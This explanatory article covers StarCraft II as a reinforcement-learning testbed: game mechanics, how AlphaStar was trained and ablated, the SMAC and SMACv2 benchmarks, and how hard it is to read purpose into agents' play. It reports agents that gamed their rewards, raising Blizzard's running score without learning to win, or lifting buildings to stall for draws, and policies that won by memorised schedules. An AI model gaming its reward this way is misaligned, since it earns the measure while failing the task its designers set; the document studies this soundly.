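# StarCraft II as a Test for Reinforcement Learning Agents, and the Difficulty of Interpreting Their Play

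## How StarCraft II is played and how a program learns to play it

StarCraft II is a science-fiction real-time strategy (RTS) game that Blizzard Entertainment released in 2010. Players gather resources, build and fight at the same time, without taking turns. Competitive matches are usually between two players, who each build an economy and an army to destroy the other. Since 2017, researchers have also used the game to test reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. The best known of these programs, DeepMind's AlphaStar, ranked among the top 0.2% of human players in 2019.

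Researchers call a program that plays StarCraft II an agent because it observes the game and chooses actions in it. An agent can play very well even when nobody, including its makers, can easily explain its moves. People who watch an agent still talk about its plans, mistakes and motives, much as they would with a human player. The agent's win rate doesn't show whether these descriptions are accurate. Judging their accuracy requires some knowledge of the game, how training works, and what a recording of a game contains.

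### A game from start to finish

Each player picks one of three races. The Terrans are humans with infantry and tanks, the Zerg are a swarm of alien beasts, and the Protoss are an old and technically advanced alien people. The races also construct buildings differently. A Zerg worker is used up when it turns into a building, while a Protoss worker starts a building and then returns to other work. Terran players can lift some finished buildings off the ground and fly them elsewhere.

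Each side starts with one main building and a few workers. From 2015 the number of workers was twelve, until Blizzard cut it to eight in a 2026 update, described in *StarCraft II 5.0.16 Patch Notes*. In October 2026 Blizzard was testing another patch that reverses most of that update, as Kicevski reported in *Most of StarCraft II's 2026 Balance Overhaul Is Being Reversed* (2026). AlphaStar's games started with twelve workers.

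Workers gather minerals, the basic currency. A worker walks to a mineral cluster, mines briefly and carries five minerals back to base. Only one worker can mine a cluster at a time, so adding workers beyond two or three per cluster doesn't increase income. The other resource is vespene gas, which comes from geysers and is needed for upgrades and the more advanced units. In *Game Guide*, Blizzard's manual for new players, Nebu recommends between 22 and 30 workers at a base, six of them on gas.

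Players soon have to choose between building a second base and buying more soldiers. A second base brings in more minerals, but it is expensive. PCGamesN's *A new Starcraft 2 patch continues taking wild swings at the meta* (2026) lists the Protoss main building at 400 minerals, or eighty worker trips. A player who buys the base has fewer soldiers for the next few minutes and may lose to an early attack. A player who buys soldiers instead falls behind if the opponent expands.

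So the right choice depends on what the other side is doing, and the fog of war hides most of that. Players see enemy units only within sight of their own units or buildings. Nebu explains that in areas a player has explored and left, the terrain and old structures stay visible, but troop movements and new buildings do not. Players therefore scout, commonly by sending a single worker into the enemy base early on. Liquipedia's *Micro (StarCraft)* describes this as gathering information for later economic decisions. Several barracks and no second base suggest a rush, which is a very early attack. This evidence can mislead, since players also hide buildings in odd corners of the map. Players therefore routinely guess at an opponent's intentions from partial evidence, as spectators do when they watch a program play.

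Later the armies fight, unless one player avoids battle. Game Informer's *How To Enjoy Competitive StarCraft* (2012), a guide for spectators, lists several ways to win: beating the enemy army and then attacking the base, penning the opponent in and outgrowing them, or wearing them down with constant small raids. Raids work best against the workers mining minerals, who are numerous and exposed. No strategy beats all others, and *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of its agent, compares the game to rock-paper-scissors for this reason. A player wins by destroying every enemy building, but the losing player often types "GG", for "good game", and leaves before that happens. A game can last from a few minutes to an hour.

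Players divide their work into macro and micro. Nethaera's *The Big Picture on Macro and Micro* defines macro as supervising production, resources and general unit position, and micro as skilfully handling individual units or groups in battle. Both compete for the player's limited attention, so a player who is busy ordering new workers is not controlling the units in a fight.

Actions per minute (APM) and Match Making Rating (MMR) are two measures of a player. APM counts clicks and key presses. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, the paper with which DeepMind and Blizzard opened the game to researchers, put the human range at 30 to 300, with professionals often spiking above 500. APM measures speed, not whether an action was useful or hard to perform. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019), Korzekwa examined a ten-second burst at 600 APM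 by the professional Serral and found that about a third of the commands came from holding down a key. MMR is a score based only on results, which Blizzard's online service uses to rank players and match them with opponents of similar strength. The 800,000 human games that Vinyals and colleagues used averaged 153 APM and 3,789 MMR.

### Learning from a reward

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent repeatedly receives an observation, picks an action, and sometimes gets a reward, a number it is trained to increase. Vinyals and colleagues gave their agents the map as grids of numbers, such as one for terrain height and another for unit type, along with counts such as the minerals in hand. An agent's policy turns an observation into probabilities over the available actions. In these agents, the policy is a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that training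 changes little by little.

Suppose a Protoss agent has 400 minerals three minutes into a game. Its policy might give a probability of 0.6 to building a second base, 0.3 to training soldiers and 0.1 to sending a worker to scout. The agent picks one of these at random, weighted by those probabilities, and builds the second base. A real agent works in smaller steps, such as selecting a worker and then placing the building. Seven minutes later the agent wins and receives a reward of +1. It would have received −1 for a loss or 0 for a draw, and it receives 0 at every step before the end of the game.

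Training also needs an idea of what to expect. The return from step *t* is the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G(t) = r(t+1) + γ·r(t+2) + γ²·r(t+3) + …

The value estimate, v, is the agent's learned prediction of that return, G, from the present situation. If γ is 1 and there are no draws, a value estimate of 0.2 means a 60% chance of winning. After the game, the training algorithm adjusts the parameters in proportion to G − v, the amount by which the result exceeded the prediction. If the agent wins, G − v is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the agent becomes somewhat more likely to build a second base in similar positions. If it loses, G − v is −1 − 0.2 = −1.2, and it becomes less likely to do so.

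But the same win also rewards every other action in the game. The 2017 agents acted about 180 times a minute, so a single +1 covers some 1,800 actions in a ten-minute game. If the agent won despite walking three workers into an enemy army, that blunder also becomes more probable. Training can separate good actions from bad ones only over many games. Suppose the agent wins 62% of games when it builds the second base and 58% when it trains soldiers instead. It takes around 1,200 games of each kind before that gap is twice its sampling error, and this is for one decision, assuming the effects of all the others average out. Discounting makes learning harder still, because with γ at 0.99, a reward 1,800 steps away shrinks to about a hundred-millionth of its size.

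A good value estimate makes the problem easier. If the estimate drops from 0.2 to −0.5 within a few seconds, the actions taken in those seconds probably caused the drop, and training doesn't have to wait for the final result. Vinyals and colleagues' algorithm followed a game for at most forty steps, about thirteen seconds, and then used the value estimate in place of the rest of the game. But the agent has to learn its value estimates from the same sparse results, so they are poor early in training.

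Designers can also reward an agent during the game. Vinyals and colleagues tried using the running score that Blizzard computes from a player's resources, units and buildings as the reward. Most of the agents they trained on it left the starting workers to mine and built nothing further, which raised the score, but the agents never learned to win.

Training makes actions more or less probable according to what followed them, without using any reason for taking them. An action may become more probable either because it helped or because it tended to occur alongside others that did.

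Imitation learning avoids much of the early trial and error. The designers take recorded human games, show the network what the player could see at each moment, and adjust the parameters so that the action the player took becomes more probable. Vinyals and colleagues trained networks in this way to predict both the next action and the eventual winner. The method gives an agent sensible openings that it might never find by chance, but it copies people's actions without access to their reasons. A human may send a worker across the map because they suspect something about the opponent. A network can learn from thousands of examples to send the worker at the usual time, whether or not anything in the network corresponds to that suspicion.

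In self-play, the agent trains against itself or earlier copies of itself, so its opponent is always roughly the right strength and improves as it does. One player's +1 is the other's −1, so when the opponent exploits a weakness, the agent loses reward and training pushes it to repair that weakness. But StarCraft II strategies can beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that has learned to beat its latest copy may have forgotten how to beat an older one, and training can go round in circles. The usual remedy is to keep past copies in the pool of opponents, and AlphaStar's designers built a league of them. Self-play also frees the agent from human habits, so it may learn moves that no human player can readily explain.

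### What a replay records

After a game, StarCraft II can save a replay, a file of all the commands that both players gave. The game program reproduces the match by carrying out these commands again. This works because the game is mostly deterministic, and fixing the random seed (a starting number) makes the few random elements repeat exactly. The viewer can see both sides without the fog that limited each player's view. Vinyals and colleagues note that professionals routinely study their replays, even after a win.

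A replay records a player's commands and their results, but not the reasons behind the commands. Korzekwa faced this problem when he examined a game between AlphaStar and the professional MaNa. MaNa reached his highest number of actions per minute (APM) early on, by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving either new orders. Korzekwa could list every key press but could only guess at the purpose. MaNa may have been warming up his fingers, watching two things at once, or keeping himself busy in a slow part of the game.

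Researchers can ask a human player to explain a move, but to study an agent's move they can examine its network, which provides much information missing from the replay, including the probabilities of actions the agent did not take and its value estimate at each step. DeepMind published a visualisation of one game against MaNa that showed activity inside the network, the predicted outcome, and a selection of what the company called "considered actions". That phrase slightly overstates the evidence, because a probability of 0.3 for training soldiers shows that the agent might have trained them, but does not show whether it did anything like weighing that option against another.

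### What a move is for

Viewers who see an odd move usually ask what it was for. The answer could be the goal the designers trained for, a plan represented inside the network, or a purpose the viewers supply to make sense of the play.

In 2017, Vinyals and colleagues trained Terran agents against the easiest built-in opponent, with a reward based on whether they won or lost. A game that reached thirty minutes counted as a draw. None of the agents learned to win a single game. The most successful one lifted its buildings into the air, out of attack range, which made it hard for the opponent to finish the game before time ran out.

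The designers' goal, winning for a reward of +1, is the easiest of the three to establish because they wrote it down. It explains the lifting of buildings only indirectly. Nobody at DeepMind set out to build an agent that kept its buildings in the air, but a draw at 0 is better than a loss at −1, so training favoured whatever produced draws. The same reward would have favoured a sound defence at least as much.

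An internal plan would be a representation in the network of a future state, such as a building out of reach while the clock runs down, that causes the agent to issue the lift command. The network might instead have learned to link certain patterns on the screen directly to that command, and the replay could look the same either way. This agent had no memory, so it could have carried a plan from one step to the next only through what it observed in the game. An elaborate scheme is therefore unlikely, but the agent could still have made some kind of forecast within a single step.

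The viewer interprets the agent's play as stalling for a draw. This interpretation is short and sensible, and it predicts what the agent will do in the next game. The researchers themselves wrote that the agent "managed to avoid constant losses", which also suggests purpose. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Such interpretations can predict well even when the system has no plan, and they can misidentify the plan when it has one.

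More games under chosen conditions would help test the stalling explanation. Marauders, a type of Terran infantry, can hit only targets on the ground, while marines can also shoot upward, according to Game Informer. A player therefore has a good reason to lift a building to save it from marauders, but a much weaker reason to do so against marines. If the agent lifted its buildings against both alike, the stalling explanation would be much less convincing. If it lifted them only against marauders, the explanation would gain some support, although a network could have learned that difference as two separate habits.

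## Why researchers chose StarCraft II as a test

### From bot competitions to a research tool

Programs played the original StarCraft for years before researchers turned to its sequel. A 2009 interface let outside programs play Brood War, the first game's expansion, and DeepMind lists several later competitions between these bots. Most bots controlled every unit separately, at thousands of actions per minute, but according to Vinyals and colleagues, amateurs could still beat the best bots in 2017.

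In November 2016 DeepMind and Blizzard announced that they would open StarCraft II to researchers. DeepMind had already trained agents on Atari games and Go. In *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, Vinyals (2016) called the game "a useful bridge to the messiness of the real-world" and hoped that the skills it required would eventually transfer to real tasks. He also wanted agents to keep to human limits on actions per minute, because very fast control doesn't necessarily demonstrate intelligence.

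DeepMind and Blizzard released research tools for StarCraft II in August 2017. *DeepMind and Blizzard open StarCraft II as an AI research environment* (Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds, 2017) described a programming interface from Blizzard, a Linux version of the game, and 65,000 anonymised human replays, with hundreds of thousands more to come. DeepMind added PySC2, a free toolkit that connects the game to agents written in Python.

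PySC2 imitates the way people play. The agent receives a coarse map of the whole battlefield and a detailed view of the area under its camera, then chooses one of about 300 commands, many of which require it to specify a point on the screen. Blizzard's interface also offers "raw" access, which lists every visible unit and lets a program command each one without selecting it first. Vinyals and colleagues considered raw access cheating in any comparison with humans. AlphaStar still used it in its first matches against professionals, and much later research uses it too.

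### The seven mini-games

The 2017 paper included seven mini-games, each testing a small part of StarCraft II on a small map. Vinyals and colleagues considered them basic checks that an agent should pass to have any chance in the full game. They trained three neural network designs on each mini-game, for 600 million steps per run, and compared their scores with those of a DeepMind game tester and a player from Grandmaster, the top league. The table shows average scores, with the best of the three designs in the third column.

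| Mini-game | Random actions | Best trained agent | DeepMind tester | Grandmaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to a beacon | 1 | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| Collect mineral shards | 17 | 104 | 133 | 177 |
| Find and kill zerglings | 4 | 49 | 46 | 61 |
| Defeat roaches | 1 | 101 | 41 | 215 |
| Defeat zerglings and banelings | 23 | 96 | 729 | 727 |
| Collect minerals and gas | 12 | 3,978 | 6,880 | 7,566 |
| Build marines | under 1 | 6 | 138 | 133 |

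The agents did well when they only had to move a few units or shoot, but badly when they had to complete a series of steps first. Building marines, for example, takes workers, minerals, supply depots and barracks, in that order. The best of many untrained networks with random parameters built 8 marines on average, more than any trained agent.

The same designs never won a full game. A network that had only imitated human replays built more marines while playing the full game than the agents trained by reinforcement learning built in the mini-game devoted to marines. The researchers suggested starting with imitation and improving the result with reinforcement learning, as DeepMind later did with AlphaStar.

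### What makes the game hard for a program

StarCraft II has fog of war, unlike chess and Go, so Vinyals expected that a good agent would have to scout and then remember what it found. Later results only partly support the need for memory. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained networks to imitate humans and tested them against the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat. A network with no memory won 84% of its games, while one with an LSTM, a common kind of memory, won 70%. A network with a newer kind of memory won 89%, but only after twice as much training. The built-in opponent plays in a narrow range of ways, so remembering what it did may not help much, though memory could well be more useful against humans.

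StarCraft II also has far more possible actions than chess or Go. A chess player has 20 legal first moves and a Go player has 361. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that AlphaStar had about 10^26 choices at every step. Each action combines a command, the units that receive it, a target and the time until the next action. Much of the total comes from the choice of units, since there are 2^60, or about 10^18, ways to select from 60 units.

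These counts depend on the interface. The 2017 tools allowed about 10^8 actions, nearly all of them ways of dragging a selection box across an 84-by-84 screen. Many actions also have nearly the same effect, such as attacking a spot or the spot next to it. An agent still can't try them all, so AlphaStar built each action in steps, choosing the command first and then the units and the target.

A StarCraft II game also involves many more decisions than a chess game. Chess games often end within 40 moves a side, whereas the human games that Mathieu and colleagues used lasted 11 minutes on average, with well over a thousand actions per player. This makes it harder to tell which actions contributed to a win, and positions partway through a game only weakly indicate who will win. In the 2017 paper, a network that predicted the winner from a single moment did no better than chance in the first two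 minutes and was right 65% of the time after fifteen minutes.

StarCraft II keeps running while a player thinks. In chess, a clock may limit the total time, but the position doesn't change until someone moves. StarCraft II advances 22.4 times a second at its "faster" speed setting, which leaves little time to examine possible continuations. Researchers often remove this difficulty. The 2017 agents played in lock-step, meaning the game paused until the agent chose an action, but AlphaStar's 2019 games on Blizzard's public servers ran in real time.

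Finally, strategies in StarCraft II beat one another in a circle. Chess and Go have, in principle, a best way to play that no opponent can exploit, even one who knows it in advance. In StarCraft II, an opponent who knows that a rush is coming can prepare for it, so a strong player has to vary their strategy. These cycles complicate self-play, and they also complicate testing, because agent A may beat B and B may beat C while A loses to C.

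### A popular and well-kept game

StarCraft II also had practical advantages. Korzekwa points out that because the game is popular, it has very skilled players and a public that can appreciate how hard the task is. Blizzard designed it for serious competition and keeps adjusting it so that luck plays a small part and no single strategy dominates. Thousands of people play every day, so agents have recordings to learn from and opponents to test against. The ranking system rates agents on the same scale as humans.

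StarCraft II was also a useful test because Blizzard had made it for people, whereas researchers who invent their own test can make it easier for their own methods, perhaps without noticing. Because the game is software, researchers can repeat a situation exactly or run the game at more than ten times normal speed.

### Smaller tests

Few laboratories could afford to train agents on the full game. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) therefore removed the economy and kept only the fighting. The test, SMAC, has 14 battles against units controlled by the built-in AI. A separate agent controls each friendly unit and sees only a circle around it. The learning algorithm can use information about the whole map during training, but not when the agents are tested. A training run took 8 to 16 hours on gaming graphics cards.

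Several of the battles require a particular trick. In one, six zealots, which are Protoss hand-to-hand fighters, have to block a narrow passage against 24 zerglings. In another, three stalkers, which shoot from a distance, have to "kite" five zealots, which means retreating to draw them into a chase and shooting them along the way. The researchers wanted SMAC to be a standard test of cooperation between agents that each have partial information, and did not intend it for training full-game agents.

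By 2022 the best algorithms won nearly every SMAC battle. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) asked how much of this success depended on watching the enemy. They trained policies that received only the time step and the ID number of the unit they controlled. On several maps, these policies won as often as policies with normal observations. Training this way failed to produce a good policy on only four of the 14 maps.

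A fixed timetable of moves can work repeatedly in SMAC because every battle starts with the same units in the same places and the enemy follows a script. Policies that followed such a timetable did get a little help, though, since SMAC blocks orders to attack enemies out of range, which reveals something about where the enemies are.

Ellis and colleagues then built SMACv2, which randomizes unit types and starting positions for each battle. The nearly blind policies failed on every map. Ordinary algorithms also did worse than on SMAC. *MAGIC* (2026) reports that the widely used algorithm QMIX won 92% of battles on one SMAC map with eight units a side, but 37% on a SMACv2 map with five a side.

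In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu and colleagues kept the full game but trained agents only on 1.4 million recorded human games, with no practice games. Training this way takes much less computation because the game doesn't have to run. Many standard methods for learning from recordings did badly, and one, offline Q-learning, never beat the built-in opponent. The successful agents first learned to imitate the human players and predict who would win, then used those predictions to improve on the imitation. The best agent beat DeepMind's earlier imitation-only agent in about 90% of games but was still far weaker than the final AlphaStar.

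### What a win says about skill and planning

The SMAC results show how easily a viewer can misread a win. Stalkers that retreat from zealots and then turn to shoot, a tactic called kiting, seem to be reacting to them. Samvelyan and colleagues describe kiting as the only way to win that battle, and its map isn't among the four on which the nearly blind policies failed. Some of those policies had apparently learned to kite an enemy whose position they never received, mostly by following a memorised schedule.

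An agent's wins don't show whether it looks ahead. One agent in *AlphaStar Unplugged* used tree search, which means that before acting, it tried out several actions in a learned model of the game and compared the predicted results. Its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength calculated from results, was 1578 with search and 1425 without it. Two other agents that didn't use search reached 1563 and 1548, and they beat the built-in opponent slightly more often than the agent that searched.

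By default, SMAC agents earn reward for damage and kills as well as for victory. In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two algorithms had similar win rates on SMACv2, but one earned slightly more reward. So if an agent chases a wounded enemy when it should be protecting its own units, it may be making a tactical error or doing what the reward encouraged.

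In *Two-Bridge* (Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026), five marines can either reach a beacon or destroy an enemy group, and achieving one goal ends the game. The researchers vary the number of enemies and the distance to each goal, and record which goal the agent achieves or how it fails. This can reveal different preferences in two agents with the same win rate. These preferences still need careful interpretation, because reaching the beacon earns 25 points and winning the fight earns 10. An agent that avoids combat may simply have learned which goal earns more points.

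Researchers can best test an agent's skill by changing the conditions. If the agent keeps winning when the starting positions change, it hasn't just memorised a sequence of actions. If it starts losing when researchers hide the enemy's position, it was using that information. Each result rules out a simpler explanation that a high win rate leaves open, though neither proves that the agent has a plan.

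### Doubts about the benchmark, and who still uses it

The most common complaint about StarCraft II is that it is expensive to use. DeepMind trained AlphaStar's twelve agents for 44 days, using 32 specialised chips for each agent. Panda and colleagues say that most researchers can't reproduce such a system, and that the mini-games and SMAC have become too easy. The smaller tests only partly answer this objection, because they save money by leaving out much of what made the game attractive. SMAC and Two-Bridge have no economy, and Two-Bridge also has no fog of war.

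Critics also question whether agents play the same game as humans. With raw access, a program can skip much of the looking around and accurate clicking that humans must do, and AlphaStar's first matches led to a long dispute about its speed. DeepMind responded by giving the later version a camera and a limit on its actions, and a professional player approved these conditions. The objection matters less for SMAC, because its designers compare algorithms with one another and don't claim anything about human players.

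A third doubt is whether success at StarCraft II predicts success at other tasks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* that nobody has verified how well AlphaStar copes with situations unlike its training. DeepMind acknowledges in its 2019 paper that the online games did not directly measure whether opponents could exploit the agent by playing it repeatedly. Vinyals's hope that the skills would transfer to the real world needs evidence from outside the game.

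Some researchers have switched to other environments. *SMAClite* (2023) offers battles similar to SMAC's without requiring StarCraft II, partly because designing new SMAC battles means learning Blizzard's map editor. *RTSGAMEBENCH* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses Beyond All Reason, another real-time strategy game, which has 554 types of unit and building compared with StarCraft II's 96. The benchmark also includes mini-games that each emphasise one skill, because a full game requires so many skills at once that its result doesn't show which one the agent lacked.

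StarCraft II remains in wide use. *Learning to Play* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning in games, still recommends it because it combines uncertainty, planning and the need to anticipate opponents. Much of the current work uses SMAC and SMACv2 to study cooperation. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses SMACv2 to test how agents share information, and *MASTARS* (2026) uses it to study how teams learn from recorded battles.

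Other researchers test language models on the full game. Zhang and colleagues paired a language model with a second model that predicts the next five seconds of the game, which raised its win rate against three levels of the built-in AI by 15 to 30 percentage points. In *JEV-Star* (2026), language-model play cost about $3 to $5 per full game against the stronger built-in opponents. This covers only playing with existing models, so it isn't comparable with the cost of training AlphaStar.

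*Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) uses the game to test AI systems as programmers. A coding agent receives the raw interface and an empty file, experiments for as long as it chooses, and writes an ordinary program that plays without further help from the AI. Programs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 16, 5 and 12 of their 16 test games against the strongest built-in opponent, which cheats. Strength against one opponent didn't always carry over to another. Programs that Astra developed against the strongest opponent that doesn't cheat won at most one game in six against the cheating opponent.

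It is easier to find out why an army moved as it did with these programs, because researchers can read the code and record its variables. A coding agent once noticed that its program had won only just before the time limit. It ran the game again with extra measurements and found that the army had orders to attack, but the program's list of enemy buildings was empty, so the soldiers were wandering. The agent added a systematic search, and the program won the same scenario in a third of the time.

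## How AlphaStar was trained, and what its training experiments showed

Researchers can read the code that a coding agent writes, but they can't read the reasons for AlphaStar's play from the 139 million parameters of its neural network. DeepMind documented how it trained the network, and this record shows where a habit could have come from, though it rarely explains an individual move.

DeepMind built two main versions of AlphaStar. The first beat the professionals TLO and MaNa in December 2018. The second uses a camera and plays all three races. Vinyals and colleagues described it in their 2019 paper.

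### From a list of units to an action

At each step, the second version receives an overview map and a list of the units in sight. For enemy units outside the camera view, the list gives only the owner, type and position. The list also includes facts that human players have to remember or work out, such as a visible enemy's armour upgrades.

The network first uses a mechanism called attention to compare every unit with every other unit and give each one a new description that reflects the units most relevant to it. A stalker's description can then depend on whether zealots or workers are nearby. The network places these descriptions on a map grid at the units' positions to combine them with the terrain. The result goes into an LSTM, a memory network that carries a set of numbers from one step to the next. If a scout saw a barracks two minutes ago, those numbers may still contain a trace of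 it that affects what the agent does now.

The network then builds its action in parts. It might choose "build", then one particular worker, then a spot beside the minerals, then a wait of 0.4 seconds before it looks at the game again. Each choice affects the next, so the probability of the whole action is a product:

P(action) = P(what) × P(who | what) × P(where | what, who) × P(when next | what, who, where)

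In the version that Mathieu and colleagues released, the network picks the waiting time second, before any units, so this order isn't a train of thought.

AlphaStar decides in advance when it will next look at the game. It waits 370 milliseconds on average, but sometimes several seconds, and processing adds about 110 milliseconds. If an attack begins during a long wait, the agent responds late, and a viewer may wrongly conclude that it was distracted or had decided to ignore the attack.

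Some of the agent's odd moves may also be due only to chance, because it draws its actions at random. When Mathieu and colleagues made an imitation-trained agent choose its more probable actions more often, its win rate against a built-in opponent rose from 84% to 88%.

### Habits copied from people

DeepMind first trained one network per race to imitate human players, using 971,000 replays by players rated above 3,500 MMR, the top 22%. It then trained the networks further on 16,000 games won by players above 6,200. This raised the win rate against the "elite" built-in opponent from 87% to 96% in games of Protoss against Protoss. Before any reinforcement learning, the three imitation agents averaged 3,699 MMR on Blizzard's servers, higher than 84% of players.

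An agent that imitates human players can pick up pointless habits along with useful openings. DeepMind said the first version of AlphaStar acted at a modest average speed partly because its training began with human replays.

Training data can also explain what an agent doesn't do. The second version of AlphaStar could select any set of its units anywhere on the map, which people can do less flexibly. Vinyals and colleagues observed that it hardly seemed to exploit this advantage, and they attributed this to the human data. The people in the replays couldn't select units that way, so the network had no examples to copy. A viewer who didn't know this might see restraint or a sense of fair play.

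### Rewards for following a human strategy

Reinforcement learning tends to drop strategies that take long practice. For example, an agent that already fights well with ground units will handle aircraft badly at first and lose more games when it builds them. Training will therefore steer the agent away from aircraft before it has learned to use them. DeepMind countered this with a statistic it called z.

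Each z summarises one player's strategy in one human game. It lists the first 20 buildings and units in order, and records which units, buildings, effects and upgrades appeared at any point in the game. During training, a main agent (the kind that DeepMind later tested against people) often received a randomly chosen z and an extra reward for following it. One part of this reward used the edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to make the agent's build order match the one in z. If z begins "pylon, gateway, gas plant, second base" and the agent builds the second base before the gas plant, the distance is 2 because two entries must be replaced. The other part compared the record in z with what appeared in the agent's game, and counted the items that appeared in one but not the other. Each part was active with a probability of 25%.

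An agent may therefore build an early aircraft because a human did so in a game that z summarised, regardless of what its current opponent is doing. DeepMind gave its agents no z in the online games, but they played with the same parameters, so they kept anything they had learned from the reward for following z.

Agents don't always follow z, either. In *SCC*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2020) trained a Terran agent with a similar reward and found that it only partly carried out the requested strategy. Its win rate against a copy that received no z ranged from 35% to 65%, depending on the z. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues found that an agent could collect much of the reward by building the common military units in z and skipping the critical ones. Such an army may look like a failed attempt at a known strategy or a clever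 variation on it.

DeepMind also penalised AlphaStar throughout training for straying from the imitated policy. The penalty used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. If μ(a) is the imitated policy's probability for action a and π(a) is the current policy's, then

D = Σ μ(a) · log( μ(a) / π(a) )

Suppose the imitated policy gives a probability of 0.6 to building a second base, 0.3 to training soldiers and 0.1 to scouting. If training changes these to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, D is about 0.36. If the probability of training soldiers instead falls to 0.001, and that of building a second base rises to 0.949, D is about 1.5. The penalty is much larger when the agent almost abandons something that people do than when it only changes its preferences. An action can therefore keep some probability because people took it, even if it no longer helps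 the agent win.

### Learning from wins and losses

AlphaStar's main reward was the final result, and DeepMind used no discount, so a win after twenty minutes counted as much as a win after five.

During training, the value estimate that guided learning used what both players could see. In an experiment with fixed opponents, agents won 82% of games when the estimate included the opponent's information and 22% when it didn't. The policy that chose the actions never received this information, so a high value estimate in a training game can't be taken as the agent's own confidence. The estimate may have relied on an enemy army that the agent couldn't see.

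DeepMind also introduced a method it called the upgoing policy update, which learns mainly from the stretches of a game that went better than expected. The return it assigns to step *t* is

G(t) = r(t+1) + G(t+1), if the next action turned out at least as well as expected

G(t) = r(t+1) + v(t+1), otherwise

Here r is the reward and v is the value estimate. Suppose an agent builds a second base at a good moment, then walks its army into a trap and loses. An ordinary return would count the loss against the decision to build the base. The upgoing return stops just before the blunder and uses the value estimate from that point, so training can still make the agent more likely to build the base. Adding this method raised the win rate in the same experiment from 73% to 82%. With this method, a game the agent lost may also have reinforced some of its habits.

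### The league

DeepMind built the league to keep agents from cycling through the same strategies, as they can in self-play. An older remedy, fictitious self-play, has the agent play against all its past versions equally often. DeepMind found that this didn't produce strong agents, and it wastes many games on opponents the agent already beats.

In AlphaStar's league, agents played difficult opponents more often. A past player's share of an agent's games was proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's chance of beating that player and a higher p shifts more games to the hardest opponents. For example, if p = 2 and the agent beats three past players 100%, 50% and 20% of the time, their weights are 0, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent never plays the first, plays the second in 28% of games and plays the third in 72%.

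The league contained three kinds of agent. Main agents were trained to do well against all opponents, and DeepMind later tested them against people. Of their games, 35% were self-play, 50% were against past players chosen by difficulty, and 15% were against players they could no longer beat and past main exploiters.

Main exploiters were trained to beat the current main agents. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, a main agent plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. An exploiter that always plays paper wins 40% of its games against this agent and loses 30%. The exploiter is a poor player, since anyone can beat it with scissors, but the main agent now loses reward for playing too much rock. Training reduces the main agent's use of rock towards a third, where always playing paper no longer gains anything.

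League exploiters were trained to find weaknesses in the whole pool. If every past and present player chose rock or scissors, a league exploiter would learn to play rock, which never loses to either, and the pool would then need a player that chose paper.

DeepMind trained a league of three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters. When a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reached a time limit, DeepMind saved a frozen copy and reset the exploiter to the policy learned by imitation so that it could find a new weakness. DeepMind reset league exploiters to that policy a quarter of the time and never reset main agents. The league produced almost 900 frozen players.

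Exploiters learned narrow strategies that beat some opponents and lost to others. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles among the frozen players that involved at least one exploiter, and about 200 that involved only main agents. Nine of the twelve agents in training were exploiters, which explains part of the gap.

People who watch AlphaStar play a human don't see the opponents it trained against, so they look for reasons for its behavior in the current game, where there may not be any. For example, if AlphaStar keeps soldiers at home when no attack is coming, it may have learned to do so weeks earlier, against an exploiter that attacked early. The 15% of training games played against forgotten players and old exploiters help preserve such habits.

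DeepMind also gave each agent in the first version's league its own learning objective, such as beating one particular rival or winning while building more of a certain unit. A viewer could have attributed an agent's choice of army to the state of the battle when it came from a preference that DeepMind had assigned.

### What happened when DeepMind removed parts

Vinyals and colleagues tested the components in ablation experiments, which trained agents without some of them. To save computation, they used one map, Kairos Junction, and one match-up, Protoss against Protoss. They trained only main agents, except in the league experiment. Agents trained for at most 10^10 steps, about a twentieth of the number for an agent in the full league, calculated from the reported processing speed.

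They rated each resulting agent over 11,000 games against a fixed set of test opponents. On this Elo scale, a player that never acts is rated 0, the "very easy" built-in opponent is rated 418, and the elite one is rated 603.

| What varied | Version | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Human data | None | 149 |
| | Imitation alone | 936 |
| | Reinforcement learning from the imitated policy | 1,020 |
| | The same, with the penalty for straying | 1,400 |
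| | The same, with z as well | 1,540 |
| League | Main agents only | 1,540 |
| | With main exploiters | 1,693 |
| | With league exploiters as well | 1,824 |
| Opponents | All past versions equally | 1,143 |
| | Past versions, hardest first | 1,273 |
| | Current version only | 1,519 |
| | Half current, half hardest past | 1,540 |
| Speed limit | 10% of the normal limit | 1,145 |
| | 25% | 1,419 |
| | 50% | 1,536 |
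| | 100% | 1,540 |
| | 200% | 1,411 |
| | No limit | 1,392 |

The agent that learned without human data did worse than the easiest built-in opponent in the comparison. More training might have helped it, but at this budget trial and error alone achieved very little. Reinforcement learning that started from the imitated policy added only 84 points to imitation. The largest gain after imitation, 380 points, came from the penalty for departing from the imitated policy. AlphaStar's strength therefore depended on staying fairly close to human play throughout training, so a human-looking move is weak evidence that the agent found it by trial and error.

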